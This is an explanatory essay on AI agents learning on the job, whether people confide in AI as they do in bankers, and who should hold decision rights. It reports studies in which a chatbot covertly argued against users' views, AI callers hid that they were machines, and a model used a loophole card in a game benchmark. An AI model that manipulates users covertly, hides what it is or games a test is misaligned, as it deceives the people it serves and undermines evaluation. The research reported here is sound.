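Even weak models benefit when people can explain what they know. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o people's hints on how to approach some of the hard office tasks, and its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04. A person can also give hints as an informant, without making the decision.

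### A year in business and 120 careers

Some tests that seem to measure learning mostly measure general ability. In another part of their benchmark, Cheng and colleagues had agents run a vending business for a simulated year. The agents ordered stock, set prices and dealt with refunds, broken machines, late deliveries and fraudulent emails. GLM 5.1 made an average profit of $2,884 over five runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 made $2,834. Hy3 Preview made $1,555 but finished the year only once, because the simulation stopped its other runs after 20 days without a successful order.

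Final profit also doesn't show how an agent did during the year. In a version without refunds and breakdowns, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished $495 ahead, but its running profit averaged −$10 over the 365 days because it recovered from its losses late. That difference would matter to an owner who had to pay rent during the year. The recovery might mean that the agent learned to run the business, but no agent ran the same business without its earlier experience, so the researchers can't tell how much learning contributed. Each agent also saw summaries of only its last eight or so steps.

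*Continual Learning Exam* covers a much wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 jobs, and each task has five levels. In one task, an engineer has to decide which fixes an older computer chip needs, test them, get them past a security review and write a notice for customers. Later levels build on earlier ones, and an agent that fails a level can't go on to the next. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each and 47.7% when it could revise a failed attempt after learning roughly what was wrong.

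An agent can meet most of a level's criteria and still fail it, because passing requires meeting all of them, and each level has about 27. If an agent met each criterion 99% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass only about 76% of levels. The AI marker also disagreed with people on about 3% of criteria, so some of the failures are probably marking errors.

The scores also don't show how much the agents learned. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would pass the first level in 75% of tasks, the second in 56%, and the fifth in 24%. Overall, it would pass 46% of levels, close to the best system's result. Opus 5 may have learned a lot, since later levels have more criteria and it would have had to improve to keep passing them at the same rate. The exam's designers acknowledge that to find out, someone would have to erase its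 notes before each task and compare the results.

### What newer models can do

Most of these tests used models that their developers have since replaced.

| Test | Comparison that could reveal learning | Mainly measures | Some of the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Same system, starting afresh on each problem | Learning | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 |
| Qin and colleagues | Same agent, starting afresh on each task | Learning | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
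| Cheng and colleagues, puzzles | Same agent without the earlier puzzles | Learning | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| Fu and colleagues, two-day test | Same agent's score the day before | Learning, with some noise | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Cheng and colleagues, business | None | General ability | Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5.1 |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | None, apart from a second attempt after feedback | General ability | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

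Snorkel AI still lists only the original 12 systems for its benchmark, so the best evidence about newer models comes from a board-game test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has AI agents play the opening part of a little-known wilderness game ten times. The agents can take notes. Only the last two games count, and the score is how many of 21 objectives they reach. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with the same model's score when it gets only two games.

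In July 2026, AI agents learned nothing measurable from practice. Their notes filled up with irrelevant anecdotes, and they didn't correct contradictions. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one version of the experiment when given ten games instead of two, and other leading models achieved two to three more. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games.

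For the comparison with humans, Epoch AI paid 13 people to play under similar conditions. If anything, the comparison may overstate how much they learned, because their learning score is the difference between their first two games and their last two, and they knew that the first two didn't count. In its two-game runs, the AI was told to score as high as possible from the start. GPT-6 Astra also scored above the median person overall. It found a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, as the best human player had, and Epoch AI then banned the card.

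Software around a model can also make a large difference. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas, August 2026) describes an agent from the company Prime Intellect that improves its own instructions, memory and helper agents as it works. With Claude Opus 5, the agent scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. This beat the reported score for human experts. The same model ranked first on the *Continual Learning Exam* but passed less than half the levels, so results from one kind of learning test may not carry over to another.

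The scores from earlier in 2026 therefore probably understate what current agents can learn. But the board game has fixed rules, and a player soon finds out whether a plan worked. A bank may wait two years to learn whether a loan was a mistake, while the town keeps changing. The game shows that agents can now improve with practice, but it doesn't test whether they notice when something they learned is no longer true.

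### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that even a very large model will need to keep learning on the job after its training. Their hypothesis is that in many problems the world is far larger and more complex than the agent that has to act in it. The agent can't observe everything, and it couldn't store the best response to every situation even if those responses were known.

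An agent like this has to rely on approximations, and a good approximation in one place may be a bad one elsewhere. It can therefore do better by continuing to learn about whatever part of the world it is in. For example, an agent at a bank in a fishing town could learn about boat prices and the herring season, and let its knowledge of ski resorts fade. On this view, both the learning and the forgetting would help even if nothing in the town ever changed, because the agent has limited room for detail.

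Faster computers would not necessarily solve the problem. Other people and machines are part of the world, so the world becomes more complex as they become more capable. If every firm in town used AI to set its prices and choose its suppliers, a bank's model would have more changes to track.

The hypothesis resembles Hayek's argument that no central board can know every circumstance of time and place. If the hypothesis is right, a model that a distant company trains once and never updates will miss things that matter. But the argument applies to any limited agent, including a person. A bank manager can't know everything about her town, and she copes by learning as she goes. So the hypothesis supports having a decision-maker who learns on the spot, but gives no reason why it must be a human. An AI agent that reads the branch's messages and sees how its loans turn out would also learn on the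 spot, although it would miss any signal that nobody records.

How far the hypothesis applies to a given decision is an open question. Lending in one small town may involve a few hundred firms, and a current model could read a page about each of them every morning. The more of the relevant facts an agent can look up, the less it matters that it can't store everything about the world.

### When one copy learns something

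AI agents can share what they learn faster than people can. If a bank ran a copy of the same agent in each of a thousand branches, every copy could read a useful note within seconds of one copy writing it. By contrast, a loan officer at BancoEstado who resigned had a few weeks to brief one successor.

Sharing experience would help most with rare events, where learning from examples is otherwise weakest. If a certain kind of fraud occurs at each branch once in 30 years, a bank with 1,000 branches would see it about 33 times a year, and agents that pooled their experience could learn what the cases had in common. Sharing would also speed up learning about patterns that emerge slowly. The branch that needed 20 months to complete 200 loans could have 200 examples within two months if it shared results with nine similar branches.

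Privacy limits how much a bank can share. A client who tells his branch about his divorce doesn't expect an agent in another city to read about it. The bank could remove his name and keep the general lesson, but in a small town the remaining details may still identify him. If several banks rent the same model from one AI company, each will also object to its rivals learning from its clients. *Hivemind*, the design for agents that learn from colleagues' daily work, avoids that conflict only if the sharing stays inside one organisation.

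A lesson learned in one place may also be wrong in another. An agent in a seaside town might learn that cafés which miss a payment in February usually catch up by July. In a ski resort, a café that can't pay in February is probably in serious trouble. In Trainee-Bench, notes from one day misled agents doing the same kinds of task the next day. An agent should therefore record where and when it learned each lesson, and from how many cases. Such labels are hard to attach to lessons stored in a model's weights, which is another reason to keep local lessons in notes instead.

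Mistakes spread as easily as good lessons. If a bank manager wrongly decides that florists are bad risks, florists in one town suffer, and they may find another bank. But florists everywhere could lose their credit in the same week if an agent writes that mistake into shared notes. A bank could reduce the danger by trying each new lesson in a few branches first and comparing their results with other branches'. That would delay good lessons too, and facts with a half-life of 30 days would lose three quarters of their value during a two-month trial.

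## Will people confide in AI as they do in people they know?

Copies of an AI agent can share a fact only after one of them has heard it, and people choose whom they tell. Suppose the business owner learns in February that his largest customer is leaving, but the loss won't show in his bank account until April. If he mentions it to the bank manager over coffee, the bank has two months' warning. Whether he would also tell an AI depends on why he confides in her and how many of those reasons would apply to an AI.

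Their relationship gives them occasions to talk. He comes in about a faulty card reader and, on his way out, mentions the customer, something he would never have made an appointment to report. An AI is easier to reach, even at midnight, but he still has to raise the subject himself.

He also has a reason to be truthful, because he will need the bank again. Let G be what he would gain by hiding the loss, p the chance that the bank finds out, v the yearly value to him of the bank's goodwill, and δ the weight he gives each year compared with the one before. If the bank would withdraw its goodwill for good once it found out, honesty pays when:

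G < p × δv / (1 − δ)

With v = 2 and δ = 0.9, his expected future goodwill is worth 18. If hiding the loss would gain him 10, honesty is better for him if p, the chance of discovery, is above 10/18, or about 56%. An AI could provide much of this incentive, because his future dealings are with the bank, whoever takes his call, and a system that keeps every record and checks every payment would raise p. But part of v may be personal. The manager can think less of him, and he may feel he owes her some candour because she once gave him extra time.

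The formula applies better to lies than to silence. If he says nothing in February, nobody can easily prove that he knew, so p is low. He will volunteer bad news early only if he expects to benefit, such as by getting more time to repay instead of a lower credit limit.

People who share a background can also talk in hints. If a supplier says "It's been quiet since the cannery changed hands," anyone who knows that the cannery buys half of what he makes will recognize a serious warning. An AI that had read the local news and his invoices might understand it too, or could ask what he meant. But he may have hinted so that he could deny it later, and he loses that protection if the system asks him to spell it out and then stores the transcript.

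### Job interviews with a voice agent

An AI can get useful information from strangers, at least when they want to talk. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned 67,056 of 70,884 applications to three groups, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some spoke to a voice agent that told them at the start that it was an AI, and some could choose between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that the company assigned directly to a human or the AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

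Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, although the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

Recruiters gave higher scores to applicants they had not interviewed themselves, which may partly reflect generosity. But generosity alone should have brought in weaker workers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a newer version of the paper, reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

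The AI seems to have gained more from consistency than from closeness. It held a comprehensive interview 42% of the time, compared with 39% for the human recruiters, and still adapted its follow-up questions to each applicant. When recruiters ask questions in different ways, some of the difference between applicants' answers comes from the recruiters, and a more consistent interviewer removes some of that noise. Applicants also reported gender discrimination about half as often with the AI (3.30% compared with 5.98%). But 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the AI had technical problems in 7% of cases.

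Another hiring trial, *Better Together* (2025), randomised about 37,000 applicants and found a difference in the same direction. The pass rate in the final human interview was 54% for those who came through a process with an AI interview and 34% for those who came through the usual process. The difference has a standard error of 12 points, so it could be due to chance.

When job applicants in the Philippines could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Perhaps weaker applicants hoped the AI would be gentler. But a job applicant has good reason to talk and mostly has good news to tell, while the business owner has something he would rather keep to himself.

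### Embarrassing questions

Some people find it easier to tell a machine embarrassing things, because nobody is there to think badly of them. In *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, Vereckey describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt and said whether they would rather explain it to a person or an AI. Most chose the person if the debt came from something like unavoidable medical bills, but the AI if it came from something embarrassing, such as frivolous spending.

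Those debts were imagined, but in another of the experiments people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and earned more for disclosing more. They justified their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human adviser and 15% of the time when writing to an AI. A lender might not want fewer justifications, because some contain information it needs, such as "I paid late because the cannery paid me late."

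Other research also finds both gains and losses. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a person about crime, violence and their finances, although only six people in the second round were more comfortable with the AI. Some participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) opened up because they felt less social pressure, while others gave shallower answers because they saw no need to make an effort for a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* goes against the idea that people generally prefer to confide in machines. Embarrassment may explain part of the disagreement, because an interested human listener may draw out more when people have little to be ashamed of.

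Interviewing people can also change the views the interviewer is trying to learn. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which an AI asked people to explain their views on immigration and tariffs. Their answers became deeper and more specific, but their views were also slightly more polarised when researchers asked again later. A borrower who talks himself into optimism about next year during a long interview might then be a less reliable source on it.

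Telling an AI about his gambling debts spares a borrower the embarrassment of telling a bank manager, but the bank can still cut his credit, and may be more likely to if the AI puts every word in his file. One source says that an AI loses its appeal if people worry that a human will eventually see what they told it. That is a remark rather than a finding, and none of the experiments gave participants a lender who could use their answers against them. The objections of Meta's employees to having their work recorded suggest that such worries can be strong.

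People don't always guard their privacy, however. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, and many shared more personal information than they needed to. They shared less when they could edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help. If people tell chatbots too much at first and later regret it, a lender might not be able to rely on their candour for long.

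### Promises to a machine

Debt collection provides the clearest evidence that something is missing when the listener is a machine. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that uses both AI and human callers to chase missed payments. In a random sample of late borrowers, AI called half of them until the fifth day after the due date, and then people took over. People made all the calls to the other half.

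By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers had. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but hardly narrowed after that. A year later, the borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less, and they were 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each later payment. When the first call came from an inexperienced person, or at a weekend, repayment soon recovered. But those callers were much more effective than the AI to begin with, so a person as ineffective as the AI might also have done lasting harm.

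Callers try to get borrowers to promise aloud to pay. About 44% of borrowers who answered a call from the AI made this promise, roughly 21 percentage points fewer than when a person called. Borrowers also kept promises to the AI less often. Those who had promised a person were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the same day, even though they had until the end of the next day.

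A promise also helps a lender predict who will pay. Borrowers who promised a human caller they would pay were 25 points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who spoke to one and made no promise. With the AI, the difference was 13 points, so by this measure a promise to the AI was about half as informative. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to an AI, and cite research in which people found it less unpleasant to do wrong in front of a machine.

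The AI callers date from 2021 and 2022, and their conversations lasted 28 seconds on average. The most effective upgrade raised collections over the first five days by 3 points, closing a quarter of the gap. A current voice agent would hold a far better conversation, which might close much of the rest. It is less clear that this would make people feel bound by a promise to a machine.

The human callers did not know the borrowers either. The company usually passed an unpaid case to a different caller each day, so the callers' advantage over the AI did not come from a relationship with the borrower.

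### Advice with a banker behind it

A human stranger also made a difference in an experiment that Yang and colleagues ran at a German savings bank. They offered customers ten personal loans to invest in, with €100 for each. Customers decided on each loan, received advice, and then decided again. In the main analysis, customers' decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from an AI and a banker who had the final say than when it came from an AI alone. The difference was 21 points for riskier loans, but for safer ones it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

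Customers followed the advice about as much when the bank attributed it to a banker without mentioning the AI, so they did not seem to expect a banker and an AI together to be especially accurate. A later online experiment pointed instead to emotional trust, meaning that people felt more comfortable relying on a person.

The study had only 130 customers across all its groups, and it measured whether people take advice, not whether they confide. A customer can follow a banker's recommendation without telling her anything. Still, the result suggests that a bank could try having a named employee vouch for the questions its AI asks.

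### Persuading people and being trusted by them

Since those experiments, AI has become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. On a 100-point scale, the models shifted people's views on British policy questions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the questions and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

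In the last experiment, an AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

This looks like the opposite of the debt-collection result, but the AI was several years newer, and giving away part of a small bonus is easier than paying an overdue bill. Nobody told the donors whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so their gifts do not show that people feel obliged to a machine. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers when they did not disclose that they were AI. Disclosing it at the start of the call cut their success rate by 80%.

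Persuading people also takes a different ability from being a confidant, who usually does better to say less. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in persuasion to how much information it could fit into a conversation. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

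Confiding in someone also carries a different risk from listening to an argument. People can at least try to judge an argument when they hear it, although those in these experiments were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A person who shares a secret depends on what the listener does with it later, which he cannot judge from how well the listener talks. If the listener is good at changing his mind, that might even make him wary. The effects of persuasion can also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted them again after five to ten months, and that its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

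People might come to trust a chatbot more if they use it every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary use. Over the first four weeks, average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

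This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The main difficulty was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. Even users who heard the arguments were barely persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a long discussion.

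Users trusted the chatbot about as much when it had a hidden agenda, but they found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. If a bank's agent used every chat about cash flow to sell insurance, customers could soon talk to it much less, and the bank would have fewer chances to learn something useful from them.

In the experiment, everyday money and work topics appeared in 4.5% of conversations. At ten conversations a week, the minimum that Velez and colleagues paid for, that is about one every two weeks, which is probably more often than most borrowers speak to their bank. However, asking a chatbot how to word an invoice discloses much less than telling it that the customer being invoiced is about to leave.

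### Personal agents that read the messages

A personal agent may learn about people through their accounts, without their confiding in it. OpenAI's Dots, which compete with Meta's Muse, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). The figure does not show how many of their other accounts these people connected.

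If the business owner gave such an agent access to his email, it could read the customer's cancellation in February, before he had told anyone. It could also learn the background needed to understand his hints, such as who the cannery is and how much it buys. It would still miss whatever he says only in person or on unrecorded phone calls.

But this agent works for him, and the bank would learn only what he let the agent pass on. He could have it forward the cancellation to the bank, which would be more convincing than his word, or he could tell it not to, for the same reasons he had before. An agent that forwarded bad news without permission would probably lose its access, much as a bookkeeper who did the same would lose his job.

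With the user's permission, an AI agent can easily pass on what it knows about them to another agent. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a document in which their usual model described their preferences, so that the new chatbot would already know something about them. A loan officer who resigns can tell her successor only what she remembers to mention. But a profile of someone's preferences contains much less than a banker knows about a client, and the client might object to the bank having the rest of that knowledge.

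People may also come to distrust the company behind the agent. If users believed the company sold insights from their messages to lenders, they could disconnect their accounts or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. The agent would then have the least information on the subjects lenders care about.

### Tact, memory and belonging to the town

These experiments mostly compare AI with human strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. A bank could test this by randomly assigning existing borrowers to a regular call from their own loan officer, an officer they have never met, or an AI, then counting how often borrowers reported bad news before it showed up in their accounts. The bank could estimate the effect of knowing the caller by comparing the two officers, and the effect of the caller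 being human by comparing the unfamiliar officer with the AI.

No one has run such a test yet, but better AI seems likely to supply tact, memory and availability. Applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's study found the AI's interviews less natural than a recruiter's but about equally comfortable, and donors in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. AI may even have an advantage in memory, because an agent's notes can stay when an employee leaves.

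Other advantages come from the manager's position. If she betrays a confidence, she may lose her reputation in the town, and perhaps her job. An AI has nothing comparable to lose, but the bank does, and a client who can sue the bank does not have to trust its software. The bank's liability therefore seems able to replace the manager's personal risk, at least where the law is strong and the client can prove what happened.

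A loan officer's discretion is hard for an AI to replace. She can hear about a client's divorce, allow for it when he asks for more time, and leave it out of the file. A conversation with a bank's AI normally leaves a record that a manager, a regulator or a court could read years later. The bank could promise to delete the record, but the client would have to believe the promise. Discretion may matter most for early bad news, which the client doesn't have to share and can easily deny having known.

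Having a human ask also seems to matter for promises, if the debt-collection results hold for current AI. A bank could have an AI handle the facts and a person ask for the promise. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, people who took over the calls from AI made up most of the shortfall within days.

Belonging to the same community seems to matter less for direct questions than one might expect. The officers in Zhejiang got useful answers from strangers and did worse with borrowers from their own province. Belonging probably matters more with people who owe the bank nothing. A shopkeeper might tell someone he sees every week, and who shares news in return, that the firm next door has been closing early. If the bank's AI rang to ask about his neighbour's opening hours, he might well think it was spying and hang up.

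## If people hold the knowledge, must they also make the decision?

Even if people know things that an AI can't find out for itself, it doesn't follow that they must make the decisions. A shopkeeper who hangs up on a bank's AI might still talk to an employee he knows, and she could pass on what he says to the AI, which could then decide on the loan.

### Move the decision or move the knowledge

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) starts from Hayek's idea that decisions go better when the person who makes them has the relevant knowledge. To achieve this, an organisation such as a bank can either give its branch manager the right to decide or get her knowledge to head office. Jensen and Meckling call knowledge specific if it is hard to transfer, like the quirks of one machine or client, and general if it is easy to transfer, like prices.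 By transfer they mean that the recipient understands the knowledge well enough to act on it, so sending a memo may not be enough.

Hayek argued that local knowledge could not reach a central board in time. Jensen and Meckling ask how much time and money it would take to send it, and whether better decisions would justify that. They also point out that it is hard to know beforehand which facts to send. After a loan goes bad, it may be obvious that one fact would have changed the decision, such as the loss of the client's largest customer. The manager could have sent that fact in a single line if she had known it would matter. Otherwise, she would have had to send everything she knew about every client, most of which head office would never have used. AI greatly reduces this problem because it can read thousands of pages of notes that no executive would open. It helps less with facts the manager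 never thought to write down.

Letting managers decide also has a cost, because their aims may differ from the bank's. Suppose head office has poor information about small loans, and its bad decisions cost the bank 50 a year. If managers decide, poor information costs only 10, but favouritism and supervision cost 25, for a total of 35, so the bank should let them decide. If AI then improves head office's information enough to cut the cost of its bad decisions from 50 to 30, the bank should move the decision to head office, even though the managers still know more about their clients.

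### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model to study how AI could change this choice. One of their examples is a chain with a headquarters and two cafés, each with a local manager. Running a café well requires the shop, its ovens and knowledge of what people in the neighbourhood like. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the managers and headquarters bargain over the earnings afterwards. A manager who owns her café can bargain for more because she could earn something without headquarters, so she has more reason to learn her customers' tastes.

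If nobody can transfer the manager's knowledge, she should own the café, which is Hayek's conclusion applied to a firm. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a shop it can't run without her, so ownership doesn't change its incentives, but owning the café would strengthen hers.

The answer can change if AI makes a manager's knowledge alienable, so that headquarters can own it along with the shop. Two numbers then matter. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, for example by sharing suppliers; it is 1 if coordination doesn't help. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value, from 0 to 1, that she could get without headquarters.

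In the model, the parties divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. Leaving out the part that is the same under both kinds of ownership, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Headquarters' ownership gives her the stronger incentive if:

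λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so its ownership produces more in total if this condition holds. With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination would have to raise the value of the manager's effort by more than 60%.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ were 1.4, the manager would have a stronger incentive as an owner, but headquarters' ownership could still be better if headquarters' effort mattered enough. A λ below the threshold therefore doesn't mean that managers should own their cafés.

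Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add a limit on how many cafés headquarters can think about at once. With N managers and a headquarters that can handle K cafés, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For ten managers and α = 0.2, the threshold falls steeply as headquarters' capacity grows:

| Cafés that headquarters can handle | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
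| 10 | 1.24 |

Even if headquarters had every manager's knowledge on file, it might not be able to use all of that knowledge. AI that can read all the files makes central control more attractive, even without new information about any neighbourhood.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for a real business, so their model shows the direction in which AI pushes firms but not how far any firm has moved. The model also compares central with local ownership, and either kind of owner could use people or machines to make decisions. When headquarters owns everything, the manager loses control of the café, but her effort to learn what the neighbourhood wants still adds value.

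### Cookies, satellites and department stores

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system, a program built from written rules, to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to give out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers chose what each store would stock. More recently, the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* reported that factories which used more predictive analytics became more efficient and centralised more decisions.

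The four largest firms' share of American retail sales also rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But a large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, and most of this growth came before modern AI, so these figures are weak evidence about who will make decisions in the future.

Information technology has also moved decisions away from headquarters. Jensen and Meckling compare Mrs. Fields with the department-store chain J.C. Penney, which invested in satellite television at about the same time. Its central buyers in New York could then show goods to local store managers, who chose what to stock using their knowledge of local tastes. Jensen and Meckling conclude that new technology centralises decisions if it mainly brings local knowledge to headquarters, and decentralises them if it mainly brings headquarters' knowledge to local managers.

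In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb makes a similar argument in reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. In a franchise, headquarters has much of the tacit knowledge, such as how to market the product and manage suppliers, while many local decisions follow a written manual. If AI made headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers some of a large company's tools while leaving business decisions to them.

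Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outward, but argue that central control would still prevail where coordination matters greatly. Goldfarb's reply is most convincing for businesses that gain little from being run together. It also depends on owners being free to act on the AI's advice. A franchisee with an excellent forecast may still have a contract that fixes her menu. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) argues more generally that AI flattens a hierarchy only if the organisation redistributes the authority to decide.

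Centralisation might also reinforce itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) sets out a theory in which a central AI that works well attracts more decisions and data, which strengthen the case for giving it still more. Goldfarb expects competition between AI developers, and access to open models, to limit this concentration.

### What happens to an informant's effort

If an AI makes the decision, people may work less hard to find things out. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem. As in Stein's model of loan officers, a person has less reason to learn something if somebody else may decide without using it. But in this model an AI also looks for the answer, and the employer chooses whether the AI or the person makes the final decision.

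Suppose a bank can fund one of several local projects. The best one would earn the bank 100. Its employee prefers another, which would earn the bank 90. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, and the bank's favourite is worth 0.5 to her. The AI has a 60% chance of finding the best project. The employee can also investigate, and a chance e of success takes effort equivalent to a personal loss of e²/2, so she works until her chance of success equals what she would gain by succeeding.

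If the AI has the decision right, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing. She gains 0.4 on average from succeeding, so she succeeds 40% of the time. If she has the decision right, success always lets her choose her favourite. Without it, she would have to rely on the AI, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to her. She therefore gains 0.7 from succeeding and does so 70% of the time. The bank can expect to earn:

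AI decides: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 90 = 74.4

Employee decides: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 81

The bank does better by letting her decide, partly because the right to decide gives her a reason to look closely at the projects, even though she will sometimes choose one that suits her more than it suits the bank.

This reason for letting people decide weakens as AI improves. If the AI found the best project 95% of the time, the bank would earn about 95.2 with the AI in charge and 92.4 with the employee in charge. In the model, the AI should always decide once its chance of success reaches the ratio of the two favourites' values, which is 90% here.

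A moderate improvement in the AI can also lower the bank's expected earnings. If the AI decides and its chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, those earnings fall from 77.6 to 72.4, because the bank loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the better AI. Athey and colleagues note that an employer might therefore prefer a less reliable AI, to stop people from falling "asleep at the wheel". However, the example generously assumes that the employee would learn everything if she had no AI to rely on. A bank could also reward her directly for useful reports, instead of giving her power over loans as an incentive.

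### Honest reports and bargaining power

Athey and colleagues assume that the employee can keep quiet but can't lie, because the bank can verify whatever she reports. This assumption fits soft information poorly, such as a loan officer's impression that a client is honest. If she wants her client to get the loan, she can slant her report even though she no longer has the authority to approve the loan.

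One remedy is to have her state the chance of default as a number and pay her by how close she comes. Suppose the bank pays her B × [1 − (r − y)²], where B is the full bonus, r is the chance she reports, and y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if he repays. If she really thinks the chance is p, reporting something else reduces her expected pay by:

B × (p − r)²

An officer therefore earns the most on average by reporting honestly, but a small lie reduces her bonus only slightly. With a bonus of €1,000, an officer who believes the risk is 20% and reports 10% loses only €10 on average. A grateful client may be worth more than that to her. The bank also can't score her on applicants whom the AI refuses, unless it lends small amounts to a few of them chosen at random.

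Becoming an informant can also weaken an employee's bargaining power. Suppose a café earns 100 with its manager's knowledge and nothing without it. If headquarters owns the café and splits the gain equally with her, each gets 50. Once headquarters has recorded what she knows and can earn 90 without her, she adds only 10, and her half is 5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect workers in this position to invest less in learning. A manager who foresees the recording may withhold her most useful knowledge. She has more leverage if her knowledge goes out of date quickly, because headquarters has to keep asking her for updates.

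An informant may have more influence than her job title suggests, though. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) uses an established distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which depends on who has the information and the practical ability to shape the decision. If an AI approves every borrower the loan officer calls honest, she is in effect choosing the borrowers. An officer who signs whatever the AI recommends has formal authority but little real authority.

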